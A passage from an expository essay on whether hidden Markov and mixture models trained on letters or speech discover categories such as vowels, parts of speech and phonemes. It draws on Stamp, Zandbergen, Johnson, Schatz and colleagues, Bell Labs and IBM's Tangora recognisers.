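State 1 emits one of the vowels in the first five rows 65% of the time, while state 2 emits "a" less than once in a thousand symbols and the others almost never. The consonants t, n, s and h show the opposite pattern, though t does so slightly less clearly. The model was not given the category "vowel" or a list of vowels.

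The transition table shows that the states also tend to alternate. As a check, Hayes's repeat of Markov's count can be used, which covered 20,000 letters of an English translation of *Onegin*, without spaces. The next letter was a vowel 17.5% of the time after a vowel and 52.6% of the time after a consonant. Stamp's model has higher figures, 25.6% and 71.6%, as expected if the space counts as a vowel. In "cold night", the d is followed by n if spaces are left out, but by a space, which belongs to state 1, if they are kept. Likewise, the final e of "the" is followed by a space, which is in the same state as the e.

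Stamp finds it curious that the space behaves like a vowel. This is probably because most words in English text begin and end with consonant letters, so a space, like a vowel, usually has consonants on both sides. The letter y is, in Stamp's words, "not even sometimes a vowel", although it sounds like one in "only" and "system". It often comes at the end of a word, just before a space, where a consonant would usually be. The states therefore group symbols by their position in written text. "Vowels" is a good short name for state 1, but someone who relied on it would wrongly predict how the model treats y and the space.

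The trained model's starting probabilities reflect almost nothing about English. They went to 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, so the model can begin only in the consonant state. Training used one long sequence, which had only one beginning, so this zero, like those Rabiner and Juang warned about, results from a shortage of data.

A reader can also use the numbers to predict behaviour that the name "vowels and consonants" does not suggest. Since t and h both belong to state 2, the model gives nearly the same probability to either order. The forward calculation, applied to Stamp's table from the start of a text, gives "the" a probability of 0.000460 and "hte" a slightly higher one, 0.000488. The model has plainly learned very little about which consonants can follow which.

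Stamp's figures for the fit support this. Before training, the model's uncertainty about each symbol was equivalent to a choice among about 27 equally likely symbols. After training, it was equivalent to a choice among just under 16. A model that used only the frequency of each symbol and ignored order would already reach about 17, using the frequencies from the trained model. Most of the improvement therefore came from symbol frequencies, and the rest came from the alternation that makes the model so readable.

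Correcting the model is harder than reading it. Suppose a linguist wants y to count as a vowel. Raising its probability in state 1 and retraining would probably fail, because retraining would lower it again, as the original training did. Setting its probability in state 2 to zero would work, since Baum–Welch training leaves a zero probability at zero. But the model would then probably fit the text less well, and it would be wrong about the y in "yes". Spelling uses y for two different sounds, and no setting of a two-state model can reliably separate them.

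### What additional states represent

Stamp reports that Cave and Neuwirth trained models with up to 12 states and could still interpret them sensibly. Thinkinator's *Fun with R and HMM's*, a blog post that repeats the two-state experiment, says that finding those interpretations takes someone "smart and patient".

Adding a third state usually splits the consonants into two groups. René Zandbergen's *Application of Hidden Markov Modelling* (2019), on the website voynich.nu, reports results for two Latin texts, one Italian and one German. Zandbergen used a separate state for the space, so the three states below cover only letters.

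| Text | State with the vowels | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattioli (Latin) | i e a u o y | t s r n m d b x | c l p q v f g h z k |
| Pliny (Latin) | e i a u o y w | t s m x | n r c l d p q b v g f h z k |
| Dante (Italian) | e a o i u h | n r l | t s c d m p v g f b q z x |
| *Tristan* (German) | e i a u o y | n r c x | s t h d l g m b w f and five others |

The model groups the vowels together in every text. In Italian, it also groups h with them. Zandbergen attributes this to the frequent use of h in "ch" and "gh", where it stands between a consonant and an e or i and only changes how the consonant sounds. As with y in English, the letter's position is a poor guide to its sound.

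The consonant groups are harder to name, and Zandbergen numbers them. In Italian, n, r and l often come before another consonant, as in "canto", "parte" and "alto", so one might call them consonants that close a syllable. In Latin, t, s and m are common at the ends of words. But r, n, d and b are in the second state for one Latin text, Mattioli, and in the third for the other, Pliny, so a grouping found in one text may not hold for Latin in general.

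The third state also improved the fit only modestly for Latin and Italian. Zandbergen measured fit as the distance between the real frequencies of letter pairs and those the model produced, so lower is better. For the Mattioli text, the distance fell from 0.157 with no training to 0.093 with two states and 0.083 with three. The third state helped more in German, where it reduced the distance from 0.136 to 0.113 and moved c out of the vowel group.

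### From letters to phonemes

If the training data are phonemes instead of letters, the two sounds of y become two symbols, and the quirks of spelling no longer affect the model. People still have to supply the list of phonemes and transcribe the words.

In *Learning phonological categories* (2009), Goldsmith and Xanthos compared three methods to see how much of phonology can be recovered solely from which symbols occur near each other. The oldest, by the Russian linguist Boris Sukhotin, first treats every symbol as a consonant, then repeatedly reclassifies as a vowel whichever symbol is most often next to consonants. The second uses matrix algebra to find the main dimensions along which symbols differ in their neighbours. The third is a hidden Markov model. All three found the distinction between vowels and consonants, which Goldsmith and Xanthos call "fairly robust". Their agreement is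 good evidence that the distinction is present in the data and isn't a by-product of one method.

They then extended the two newer methods to vowel harmony. Caplan and Kodner's *Vowel Harmony as a Distributional Learning Problem* defines this as a restriction that divides a language's vowels into classes and requires all the vowels in a word to come from one class, whatever consonants are between them. Turkish, Finnish and Mongolian have it, but English does not. Knowles's thesis *Vowel Harmony* (2012) gives the example of the Turkish plural, where "ev" (house) becomes "evler" but "top" (ball) becomes "toplar", because the ending's vowel matches the vowel before it.

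In Finnish, the ending that means "in" has two forms, as in "talossa" ("in the house") and "kylässä" ("in the village"). The vowels a, o and u belong to one class, and ä, ö and y, which speakers make further forward in the mouth, belong to the other. The vowels i and e can occur with either. In a two-state model that had captured this pattern, one state would mostly emit a, o and u, and the other ä, ö and y, while both would emit i and e. Each state would tend to follow itself, rather than alternate with the other as in Stamp's model, because a word that starts in one class normally stays there.

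Someone has to remove the consonants before a model can find this. Knowles explains that a model sorting symbols into two groups is likely to find the most obvious grouping, vowels and consonants, and that intervening consonants weaken the connection between one vowel and the next. One could use a two-state model to find the vowels and then train a second model on those alone, but Knowles uses vowel lists prepared in advance, partly because interpreting the result requires knowing how each vowel is pronounced.

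Goldsmith and Riggle (2012), in *Information theoretic approaches to phonological structure*, added a separate level containing only vowels to a different probabilistic model of Finnish. This did not improve the analysis, although they had expected it to because it made harmonising vowels adjacent. The vowel-only level left out patterns between vowels and consonants that also mattered.

Knowles adds that a method should fail to find vowel harmony in a language that has none, a requirement that applies to any search for categories. A two-state model trained on the vowels of English words will still have two states, and a determined reader could probably name them. The model's probabilities are evidence of harmony only if the two states emit clearly different vowels and each state strongly tends to follow itself. A comparison with languages like English shows how strong that tendency has to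 be.

### Different numbers, same output

The names "state 1" and "state 2" are arbitrary. If Stamp had swapped the two rows and the two columns of the transition table, the two columns of the emission table and the two starting probabilities, every string would have kept the same probability. As Thinkinator's post notes, nobody can tell in advance which state will get the vowels. In a model with 12 states, the labels can be arranged in 479,001,600 ways. Two people who train the same kind of model therefore can't assume that their third states correspond, and have to match states by what each one emits and what follows it.

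Extra states create a more serious ambiguity than relabelling, which is harmless once one knows about it. Suppose we replace Stamp's consonant state with two copies, each with the original emission probabilities and the original 0.716 chance of moving to the vowel state. We can then divide the 0.744 chance of going from vowel to consonant between the copies in any proportion, and do the same with the 0.284 chance of going from consonant to consonant. Whatever the split, the three-state model gives every text the same probability as the two-state one. Its transition table might suggest that one kind of consonant follows vowels much more often than another, even though there is only one kind.

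No other two-state model gives the same output as Stamp's, except the same model with its state labels swapped. This is because its two states emit different symbols and lead to different successors. Models with different probabilities can give the same output when they have more states than the data require, and people seldom know how many states the data require.

Results also vary because training may stop at different solutions depending on its starting values. The usual remedy, which Knowles recommends for vowel harmony, is to train several times from different random values. Repeated experiments on vowels and consonants agree well, as Stamp's and Thinkinator's do on the vowels and the space. Such agreement is a better reason to trust a category than a neat result from a single run.

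### States that nobody can name

The Voynich manuscript is a handwritten book, probably from the fifteenth century, in a script that nobody has deciphered. Baum–Welch training needs only a sequence of symbols, so Zandbergen could fit the same model to a transcription of the manuscript. In all four known texts the most frequent letter was a vowel, so Zandbergen used the name "vowel" for whichever state included the manuscript's most frequent character, transcribed as o. Zandbergen says this is only a convention, and it would apply equally well to a text that had no vowels.

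With two states, the supposed vowel state contained more than half of the characters, unlike in any of the four known texts. With three states, the group sizes were more normal, but the distance between real and modelled pairs was still 0.185 to 0.280, depending on the transcription, compared with 0.079 to 0.113 for the Latin, Italian and German texts. Zandbergen also cites a 2011 study by Reddy and Knight, whose results suggest that a two-state model does not identify vowels and consonants in the manuscript.

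The groups depend partly on how people transcribe the script. One system, Eva, writes c and h as separate characters, while another, Cuva, often uses the single character "ch". In Zandbergen's three-state results, the sign transcribed as e is in the same group as o and a under Cuva, but in a different group under Eva. Earlier work with methods such as Sukhotin's classed the sign transcribed as y as a vowel, but the Markov models tend to put it with the consonants. No one can settle this disagreement by saying the words aloud, as they could for English.

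Stamp introduces the English experiment by imagining a Martian who understands hidden Markov models but knows no English, and argues that the Martian could easily discover the distinction between vowels and consonants. The Martian could learn from the tables that the symbols form two alternating classes, but not that one class stands for sounds made with an open mouth. Stamp's readers can label that class as vowels because they already know which letters are vowels. Everyone who studies the Voynich manuscript is in the Martian's position, and nobody is sure whether its script has vowels.

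### When a better fit does not give better categories

Vowels and consonants are an unusually easy case. Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, tried a harder one, parts of speech such as noun, preposition and adjective. Baum–Welch training is a form of expectation-maximisation, the EM of the title. Johnson trained hidden Markov models on the words of the *Wall Street Journal* texts in the Penn Treebank, where people have labelled the part of speech of every word. Johnson left those labels out of the training and used them only afterwards, to check how well the states matched the parts of speech.

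The answer depends on how one matches states to labels. In many-to-one scoring, each state receives the label it most often coincides with, so several states can count as nouns. This is generous, because a model with a separate state for every word in the text would score 100%. In one-to-one scoring, each label can go to only one state. The results below are averages over ten runs. The last row comes from variational Bayes, a related procedure that Johnson set up to favour states that emit few different words.

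| Training method | States | One-to-one accuracy | Many-to-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | 50 | 40% | 62% |
| Baum–Welch | 40 | 42% | 60% |
| Baum–Welch | 25 | 46% | 56% |
| Baum–Welch | 10 | 41% | 43% |
| Variational Bayes | 50 | 47% | 50% |

Halving the number of states from 50 to 25 raised one-to-one accuracy from 40% to 46%, even though the best 50-state model must fit the text at least as well as the best 25-state one. The larger model could contain two copies of every state in the smaller. Johnson attributes the lower accuracy to the unequal sizes of the categories. Six parts of speech account for over 55% of the words in the collection, while others are rare. Baum–Welch training spread the words much more evenly over the states, so several states had to share the common categories. With 25 states, less of this sharing was possible, but some rare categories had no state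 at all. The tendency towards an even spread may do little harm with letters, because Stamp's two states emit nearly equal shares of the symbols, 49% and 51%.

Johnson also found that accuracy often fell in the first few rounds of training, while the fit was improving. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 rounds and then rose fairly steadily, so the two are somewhat related. But anyone who stopped early because the fit looked good could have ended up with worse categories than a few rounds before. Johnson ran each model for 1,000 rounds, which took about two and a half days, and ten runs of the 50-state model from different random starts still ended with accuracies between 38% and 45%.

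The states may be meaningful even if the one-to-one score is low. Two states that both emit nouns might separate company names from units of money, a real regularity that the labels don't mark. The many-to-one score of 62% suggests that states often keep to one part of speech. To find out whether a division within nouns means anything, someone would have to examine the words and check whether it recurs in other runs.

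The next year, Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008) replied with *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*. The condition in the title matters for any claim that a system discovered its categories unaided, because if good categories depend on good starting values, whoever chose those values deserves part of the credit.

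## Models trained on unlabelled speech, and whether their categories are phonemes

Stamp's two-state model sorted letters, which are already separate in written text. In recorded speech, sounds run into one another, and nobody says a word exactly the same way twice. To learn phonemes from sound alone, a model would have to find where each one begins and ends, and which stretches of sound count as the same phoneme despite their differences.

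### Five states for broad kinds of sound

In 1982 A. B. Poritz trained a hidden Markov model directly on speech. It had five states and could move from any state to any other. Furui (2009), in *40 Years of Progress in Automatic Speaker Recognition*, describes it as a way of recognising who is speaking, whatever the person says. Juang and Rabiner (1986), in *Mixture Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models for Speaker Independent Isolated Word Recognition*, credit Poritz with being the first to combine hidden Markov models with linear prediction, which estimates each sample of a sound wave as a weighted sum of the samples just before it. Each state in Poritz's model had one set of these weights, which reflect the resonances of the mouth and throat and so describe a spectrum, the strength of the sound at each frequency.

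The states matched broad kinds of sound: strongly voiced sounds such as vowels; nasals and liquids, such as m and l; the hiss of consonants like s; the bursts of stop consonants; and silence. People chose these names after training by comparing the states with the speech, much as Rabiner and Juang did with "six". This shows that the states resemble familiar classes. Measuring how closely they agree would require labelling the speech independently and counting how often each state coincides with its class.

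Even perfect agreement would not make these classes phonemes, because phonemes distinguish words and these classes would not distinguish "sack", "ship" and "fat". All three words would follow the same path through the model, from hiss to voicing to silence to burst.

For recognising speakers, the order of the states hardly mattered. Furui reports that in later experiments by Matsui and colleagues, accuracy depended on the total number of spectral shapes in the model, regardless of the number of states. A model with a single state and many shapes, now known as a Gaussian mixture model, did almost as well as one with several states. Such a model has no transitions between states, so it cannot learn which sounds follow which, but it can still group sounds by their spectra. The best-documented test of whether phonemes emerge from unlabelled speech used this kind of model.

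### States that stand for phonetic symbols by design

Engineers at Bell Laboratories started from the phonetic symbols. In *Speaker Independent Phonetic Transcription of Fluent Speech for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1989), Levinson, Liberman and colleagues argued that the symbols of speech exist only in the mind and can be inferred only from variable sounds, just as the states of a hidden Markov model can be inferred only from its outputs. They therefore thought it most natural to let each state stand for one symbol.

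This analogy is a reason to choose a design, but it does not guarantee that training would produce such states. The engineers assigned the states themselves, one for each of 51 symbols in the TIMIT collection, and did not use Baum–Welch training. For each state, they gathered all the stretches with the matching label from 4,020 sentences that people had divided and labelled by hand, then calculated the average spectrum, its variation and the typical duration. State 26, for example, represented "sh" because its data came from stretches labelled "sh". They calculated the transition probabilities by counting pairs of symbols in the pronunciations of the Collins English Dictionary.

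Each state was therefore easy to name, but the model was not very accurate. On 180 new sentences from new speakers, it got 56% of the symbols right and inserted extra symbols amounting to another 9%. That is an error rate of 53%, calculated in the same way as word error rate.

A second version, with 43 states, was trained on one man's speech over the telephone. It got 64% of the symbols right, with 8% inserted. Levinson and colleagues print its output for a question about ships in the "north pacific ocean", where it transcribed "ocean" as something like "ohb-shun" and "ships" as "zhoozp". The system still printed the whole question correctly, because a later stage compared the symbols with a pronouncing dictionary and a strict grammar. It got 87% of words right in that test. Because the states had names, an engineer could see that the model had put a b into "ocean" and look for the cause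 in the measurements for b and its neighbours.

A later version, described in Levinson, Ljolje and Miller's *Continuous Speech Recognition from a Phonetic Transcription* (1990), had 47 states and about 191,000 parameters. It needed many of them because each sound's spectrum depended on the sound before it. To check whether the symbols captured what people hear, the engineers turned the model's transcriptions of six sentences back into speech, using its estimates of duration and a separate measurement of pitch. In an informal test, listeners understood about 75% of the 91 words. The states had therefore kept much of the phonetic content, and the dictionary and grammar usually corrected the remaining errors.

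The engineers also tried repeatedly to improve the model by re-estimating its parameters, as Baum–Welch training does, but this made recognition worse. They guessed that it would help to fix the sequence of states during re-estimation, which would keep each stretch of speech with its original symbol. Free re-estimation may have moved the states away from the sounds they stood for. Johnson saw something similar with parts of speech, where a model's fit improved while its categories got worse. But Levinson, Ljolje and Miller do not report what the re-estimated states represented, so the cause remains uncertain.

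### Training on Japanese or English

In *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain a change in how infants hear speech. At six to eight months, infants learning American English and infants learning Japanese tell the r of "rock" from the l of "lock" about equally well. By ten to twelve months, the American infants are better at it. The usual explanation is that infants have by then learned the vowels and consonants of their own language and hear every sound as one of them. Japanese has one consonant where English has r and l, so an infant who had learned the Japanese categories would confuse the two.

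Schatz and colleagues trained four models, each on one collection of recordings:

| Language | Kind of speech | Training speech | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | Read news articles | 19 h 30 min | 96 |
| Japanese | Read news articles | 19 h 33 min | 96 |
| American English | Spontaneous | 9 h 13 min | 20 |
| Japanese | Spontaneous | 9 h 11 min | 20 |

The models received no transcripts, word boundaries or lists of sounds. Every 10 milliseconds, a program reduced the recording to 39 numbers that describe the shape of the spectrum and how it is changing. Each set of numbers can be treated as a point in a 39-dimensional space. A Gaussian mixture model describes the points as overlapping clouds, each with a centre, a spread and a weight for how common it is. Training adjusts the clouds to make the recorded points probable, and here it also determined the number of clouds.

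To represent a new sound, the trained model calculates for each point the probability that it came from each cloud:

P(cloud k | point) = weight of k × density of k at the point ÷ the sum of these products over all clouds

In an invented example with three clouds, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the densities at some point are 2, 6 and 1. Multiplying each weight by its density gives 1.0, 1.8 and 0.2. Dividing these by their sum, 3.0, gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. A spoken word becomes a sequence of such lists of probabilities, with a hundred lists for each second.

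The researchers then tested whether these lists distinguished one phoneme from another. Each trial of their test, known as ABX, uses three recordings, A, B and X. For example, A and X might be the vowel from two utterances of "boot", and B the vowel from "beet", all by the same speaker. The program lines the sequences up in time and measures how different they are. It counts an error if X is closer to B than to A, and half an error if the distances are equal. An error rate of 0% means perfect discrimination and 50% means chance. The researchers needed people's transcriptions to choose the recordings for this test, but the transcriptions played no part in training the models.

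The models were better at telling apart the sounds of the language they were trained on. The model trained on the matching language did better on 81.7% of 1,295 pairs of sounds. Whether the training speech was read or spontaneous made little difference to the average error.

On English r and l, the English-trained models did much better than the Japanese-trained ones, as the American infants had done. The researchers also tested w and y, as in "wet" and "yet", which they did not expect Japanese speakers to find especially hard. The Japanese-trained models showed no comparable deficit on these sounds, so it is unlikely that they were worse at English consonants in general. To check that the result did not depend on a lucky choice of recordings, the researchers trained more models on separate portions of the data. The difference on r and l appeared reliably after one hour of training speech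 and grew with more.

### Units too short and too variable

If the usual explanation of the infants' behaviour also applied to the models, each cloud, or unit, should correspond to a vowel or consonant. Schatz and colleagues allowed for both phonemes and narrower phonetic categories, such as separate ones for the t of "top", which ends in a puff of breath, and the t of "stop", which does not. For comparison, they trained recognisers on the same recordings with phoneme labels.

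The models had 10 to 20 times as many units as their language has phonemes. For a language with forty phonemes, that would be 400 to 800 units, far more than in any phonetic description of English or Japanese that the researchers knew of.

A unit counted as active while it was more probable than all the others. The units were also active only briefly, on average for about a quarter as long as a phoneme. Phonemes in the read test speech averaged 92 milliseconds, so a typical unit was active for around 23 milliseconds, or two or three points.

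The last test used ten recordings of the same word and looked at the middle of its central sound. A single vowel or consonant category should cover all ten, at least when they come from one speaker. The recognisers trained on labelled speech passed. The models trained on unlabelled speech needed about two units for one speaker and three for ten speakers, even after a generous correction that let the researchers substitute any unit active within 46 milliseconds on either side if that reduced the count.

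Schatz and colleagues conclude that the units do not correspond to phonetic categories "in any meaningful sense". They know of no linguistic unit as short as these, and warn that the units may have no simple description.

A model can therefore reproduce a phonetic regularity without containing the category a linguist would use to state it. A linguist could say that the Japanese-trained model treats English r and l as the same Japanese consonant. That description would correctly predict the model's poor score on "rock" and "lock", but no unit in the model stands for the Japanese consonant. The regularity depends on where hundreds of clouds lie. Japanese recordings contain few sounds like the English r and l, so training presumably produced no clouds that separate them.

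The linguist's description would not help much in correcting the model, because the model has no merged category to split. Retraining on English speech is the obvious remedy, but it would move the other clouds too. The Bell Labs engineers could say what each group of numbers in their model was for, because they had grouped them by phonetic symbol before calculating any of them. This model is harder to read mainly because its numbers were not grouped that way. Its size matters less. Each cloud has 820 numbers (39 for its centre, 780 for its spread and one weight), so 400 clouds have 328,000, which is not vastly more than the Bell Labs model's 191,000.

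Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021), in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, apply the same idea to infants. They argue that little direct evidence shows infants know phonetic categories, and propose that infants first learn a perceptual space suited to speech without dividing it into vowels and consonants. The simulation makes this explanation workable but does not show that infants learn this way. Schatz and colleagues say that their evidence is not decisive and that they concentrated on a single pair of sounds. A good match on one pair leaves much of infant learning unexplained. Poli, Schatz and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants*, note that learning algorithms reproduce some aspects of early phonetic learning but still fail to follow its course over time.

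### A weak model or a strict test?

The model may have been too simple to find phonemes. It treats each point as independent of the ones before and after, and nothing in training rewards a unit for staying active for the length of a vowel, so the short durations are partly a result of the design. In a hidden Markov model, by contrast, a state can have a high probability of continuing from one point to the next.

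The model's learning algorithm was at the core of the winning entries in the 2015 and 2017 Zerospeech competitions, in which programs learn from untranscribed speech. But it succeeded there by telling sounds apart, which does not require phoneme-sized units. Schatz and colleagues have preliminary evidence that forcing the model to learn fewer units would not be enough to produce phonetic categories. They accept that other methods, including better ways of finding the boundaries between sounds, might discover them.

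Hitczenko and Feldman (2022) report that naturalistic speech contains the signal infants need to learn the contrasts of their language, so the result does not show that speech lacks this information. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that no model could find phonemes in sound alone. It does not affect the narrower point about the r and l result, for which one model without phoneme-like units is enough.

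The other objection is that the tests were too strict. Perhaps each phoneme corresponds to a group of 10 or 20 units, in which case the model would contain the phonemes in a finer code. To test this, one can label every point in a recording with its phoneme and ask how well the active unit predicts the label. A simple measure, purity, is Johnson's many-to-one score applied to sounds, so each unit counts as the phoneme it most often accompanies. Another measure asks how much of the uncertainty about the phoneme disappears once one knows the unit:

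share of uncertainty removed = (H(phoneme) − H(phoneme | unit)) ÷ H(phoneme)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a recording contains r and l equally often, so the uncertainty is one bit, and a model has four units. Two of them occur with r 80% of the time and with l 20% of the time, and the other two do the reverse. Purity is 80%, but knowing the unit still leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of only 28%. Purity is higher because it doesn't subtract the 50% that always guessing r would get right.

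Neither measure penalises splitting a phoneme across several units. If two of the four units occurred only with r and the other two only with l, both scores would be 100%, although the model would have no single unit for either phoneme. An agreement score therefore means little without the number of units, and a high score would not contradict what Schatz and colleagues found about the units' number and duration.

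It was also possible to pass their tests, since the recognisers trained with labels did. Their ABX results show that the unlabelled models preserve a good deal of information about phonemes, but nothing in the models specifies which units belong together. Schatz and colleagues argue that having categories "implicitly present" in such a model is not enough without a plausible way for later stages of processing to read them out, and evidence that infants use it. The same issue arises when researchers use probes to look for phonemes in large neural networks.

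A person could complete the missing step by sorting the 400 or more units into forty groups, but they would need phoneme labels to do so, and the resulting phonemes would come partly from those labels.

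## IBM's recognisers: what linguists supplied and what the data supplied

IBM's speech group mostly avoided this sorting problem by giving its recognisers a list of phones at the start. The group published its designs, so one can tell, for each part, what people decided and what training estimated. The claim that nobody gave a Markov recogniser any information about phonemes is false for most of these systems. It is nearly true of a version IBM described in 1988, though its units were far too short to be phonemes.

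### What people fixed in advance

The group's best-known system was Tangora, named after Albert Tangora, a typist who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. Jelinek dates the start of the work to about 1978. Users read out sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, paused after each word, and trained the system on their own voices. Its vocabulary grew from 5,000 words in the first version to 20,000 by 1988.

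In IBM's phone-based recognisers, people and training data divided the work roughly as follows:

| Part of the system | What people decided | What training estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Sound labels | What to measure every 10 milliseconds, and that there should be 200 labels | The typical sound behind each label |
| Phones | A list of 50 or so | Nothing |
| Pronouncing dictionary | One or more strings of phones for each word | Nothing |
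| Model of each phone | The number of states and the permitted moves between them | Transition and emission probabilities |
| Effect of neighbouring phones | How many neighbours to consider, and which classes of phones might matter | Which classes do matter, and for which phones |
| Language model | That each word depends on the two before it | The probability of each word after each pair |

The dictionary supplied much of the phonological knowledge. The system did not have to learn from recordings that "pat" and "bat" end in the same two phones, because the dictionary listed those phones for both words. The software built a model of each word by joining the models of its phones end to end, so every recording of a phone helped to train that phone's model, whichever word it came from. In *Lecture 6*, written by IBM researchers for a course on speech recognition, Picheny, Ramabhadran and colleagues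 (2016) give the example of recordings of "zero", which also improve the models of "three" and "four" because all three words contain r.

The dictionary also determines most of the phoneme order that Kurzweil said nobody had to specify. If no word in it begins with zdr, the recogniser can never propose such a word, and none of the trained probabilities represents that fact. A reader who wanted to know which sequences the system allowed within words could find them in the dictionary. Picheny and colleagues say that these dictionaries are generally written by hand and are "prone to errors and inconsistencies". The errors are at least simple to correct. If the system misses "the" when it rhymes with "see", someone can add that pronunciation as a second entry.

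### Linguists at IBM

When IBM set up the group in 1972, its managers thought the engineers would need linguists and lent them three. Most of the other members knew nothing about speech. Jelinek recalls that one of the linguists, Stan Petrick, offered to supply the language model, saying "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but never delivered it. The group instead took the computer scientist John Cocke's suggestion and counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a large body of text.

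Jelinek is now best known for a remark he made at a workshop in 1988: "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." People often quote it as a summary of the whole statistical approach. But in a 2004 prize lecture he tried to dispel the impression that he disliked linguists, and his 2009 recollections don't support the remark. He recalls that the three linguists returned to their old department at about the time IBM hired James and Janet Baker, and he gives no error rates from before and after. The remark is therefore a joke about a group's experience rather than an experimental result.

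His more considered view was that linguistic intuition determines the structure of a model, which describes the middle column of the table fairly well. He also said in 2009 that in statistical recognition and translation "the knowledge of linguists is added wherever it fits".

It fitted some parts of the system much better than others. The system kept phones and dictionaries, but word counts replaced hand-written grammar. Jelinek says that the engineers disliked their crude word counts and were "sure" that a grammatical approach would do better, so in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of sentences marked for grammatical structure. They wanted native speakers, not linguists, to do the marking, on the theory that errors would cancel out if enough sentences were marked. They also hoped that adding the parts of speech of the preceding words would improve the language model, but it did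 not.

### Fenones

By the late 1980s, IBM was also trying to do without the phonetic dictionary. In *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System*, Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1988) objected that such dictionaries rely on expert knowledge, which is "subjective, difficult to extract, and subject to error". An earlier IBM recogniser by Raimo Bakis gave them a second reason. It had a separate model for every word, with about one state for each 10 milliseconds of the word's average length. Given enough training speech, these word models beat phone models because they followed each word's sound in much finer detail. But users had to say every word several times, which is impractical with a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

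The group's solution was to build word models from fenones, units about 10 milliseconds long with no phonetic definition.

A program first measures 20 properties of the sound every 10 milliseconds. It compares each set of measurements with 200 stored reference sets and records the number of the closest one as a label, so each second of speech becomes a string of 100 labels. An earlier program chose the reference sets by grouping similar measurements from recorded speech, without using any information about phones.

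Someone then says a word once, and the resulting string of labels serves as the word's "spelling". In an invented example, part of "no" might produce the labels 17, 17, 17, 52, 52, 9. Another utterance will differ a little, perhaps 17, 17, 52, 52, 52, 9. To allow for this, the program replaces each label in the spelling with a tiny hidden Markov model called a fenone. A fenone usually emits its own label but can emit others, and it can also repeat or emit nothing. The program joins the fenones end to end to form the model of the word.

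One recording of a word may be untypical, so the last step uses several. For each string of fenones, the probabilities it gives to the recordings are multiplied together, and the program searches for the string with the highest product. For example, a string that gives two recordings probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 (product 0.0006) beats one that gives them 0.05 and 0.005 (product 0.00025), even though the second string fits the first recording better.

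All words draw on the same 200 fenones, so the number of probabilities to train doesn't grow with the vocabulary. A new user can train the fenones by reading a short script, without saying every word in the dictionary. Somebody must still have said each word, and the group used recordings from temporary office workers in the New York area.

Bahl and colleagues tested the result on eight speakers who had not contributed to the word models. Each read 50 sentences from IBM's correspondence, pausing between words. The word error rate was 3.5% with phone-based models and 2.5% with fenones. Both systems used the same language model of word triples. The group accepted that phone models would improve if they took neighbouring phones into account, but doubted that they could catch up with word-based models.

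So a recogniser can do well without a list of English phones, and even better than with one. People still gave it a good deal of information, including the words themselves. In an earlier experiment with a single speaker, they also required "to", "too" and "two" to have identical models, in effect specifying that these words sound the same.

A person can read less of a fenone model than of a dictionary entry. "Table" has four phones, but a half-second recording of the word would have about fifty fenones, each identified by a number from 1 to 200. Someone could look up the reference measurements for label 52, listen to stretches of speech that received it, and perhaps conclude that it covers part of a vowel. They could also check whether "table" and "tailor" start with similar strings. They would learn something about the sounds, but would not get a list of English phonemes. In this respect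 fenones resemble the brief, nameless units in Schatz and colleagues' models.

An editor who disagrees with an entry in the phonetic dictionary can change one symbol. In a fenone dictionary, no symbol stands for the t in "table", so the practical way to fix a bad entry is to collect more recordings of the word and derive the entry again.

### What Kurzweil's account leaves open

Fenones show that an engineer can build a large-vocabulary recogniser without specifying any phonemes, as Kurzweil said his team did. But they don't support his claim that his team's system discovered phonemes, because a fenone system doesn't use them.

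In a 1996 book chapter, Kurzweil advised builders of speech recognisers to include knowledge at many levels. This is slightly at odds with the 2005 passage, in which the main attraction of Markov models is how much one can leave out. The two are compatible if he meant knowledge of words, grammar and hearing, and the list of phonemes was an exception.

His published description doesn't show which kind of system he had. If his engineers joined phone models together using a pronouncing dictionary, as IBM usually did, somebody had specified the number of phones. If they used whole-word models or something like fenones, nobody needed to specify it, but the system would have had no unit for a phoneme. Both of his claims would be true of a third design, in which training builds a shared set of phoneme-sized units from transcribed speech. Checking whether he had one would require the original design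 documents or the trained model.

### From 50 phones to 125,000 triphones

IBM's other line of work kept the phones but gave each one several models to allow for the influence of neighbouring phones. Picheny and colleagues compare the k in "keep" with the k in "coop". The tongue is already moving towards the vowel, so it touches the roof of the mouth further forward in "keep".

A triphone is a model of a phone with a particular left and right neighbour. In Jelinek's example, the four phones of the word "table", T, EI, B and L, become four triphones: T at the start of the word and before EI, EI between T and B, B between EI and L, and L after B at the end. With about 50 phones, there are 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, possible triphones, which he calls "an intolerable number".

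Many of these combinations never occur in English. Many others are so rare that the training recordings contain only one or two examples, or none, but a user may still say them. The recogniser therefore has to share models between triphones that sound alike, and it needs a way to identify them that also works for triphones missing from the recordings.

*Context Dependent Modeling of Phones in Continuous Speech Using Decision Trees* (Bahl, de Souza and colleagues, 1991) describes how IBM built its decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. IBM built one tree for each of its 55 phones. Each question is whether the neighbouring phone at a certain position belongs to a certain set. For example, "Is the next sound nasal?" means "Is the next phone in the set m, n, ng?"

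People wrote the 130 sets of phones, which consisted of the individual phones and the classes that phonologists commonly use, such as p, t and k. The trees could use any set at any of ten positions, five before the phone and five after it, which gives 1,300 questions. In principle one could consider every possible set, but 55 phones can form about 36 quadrillion.

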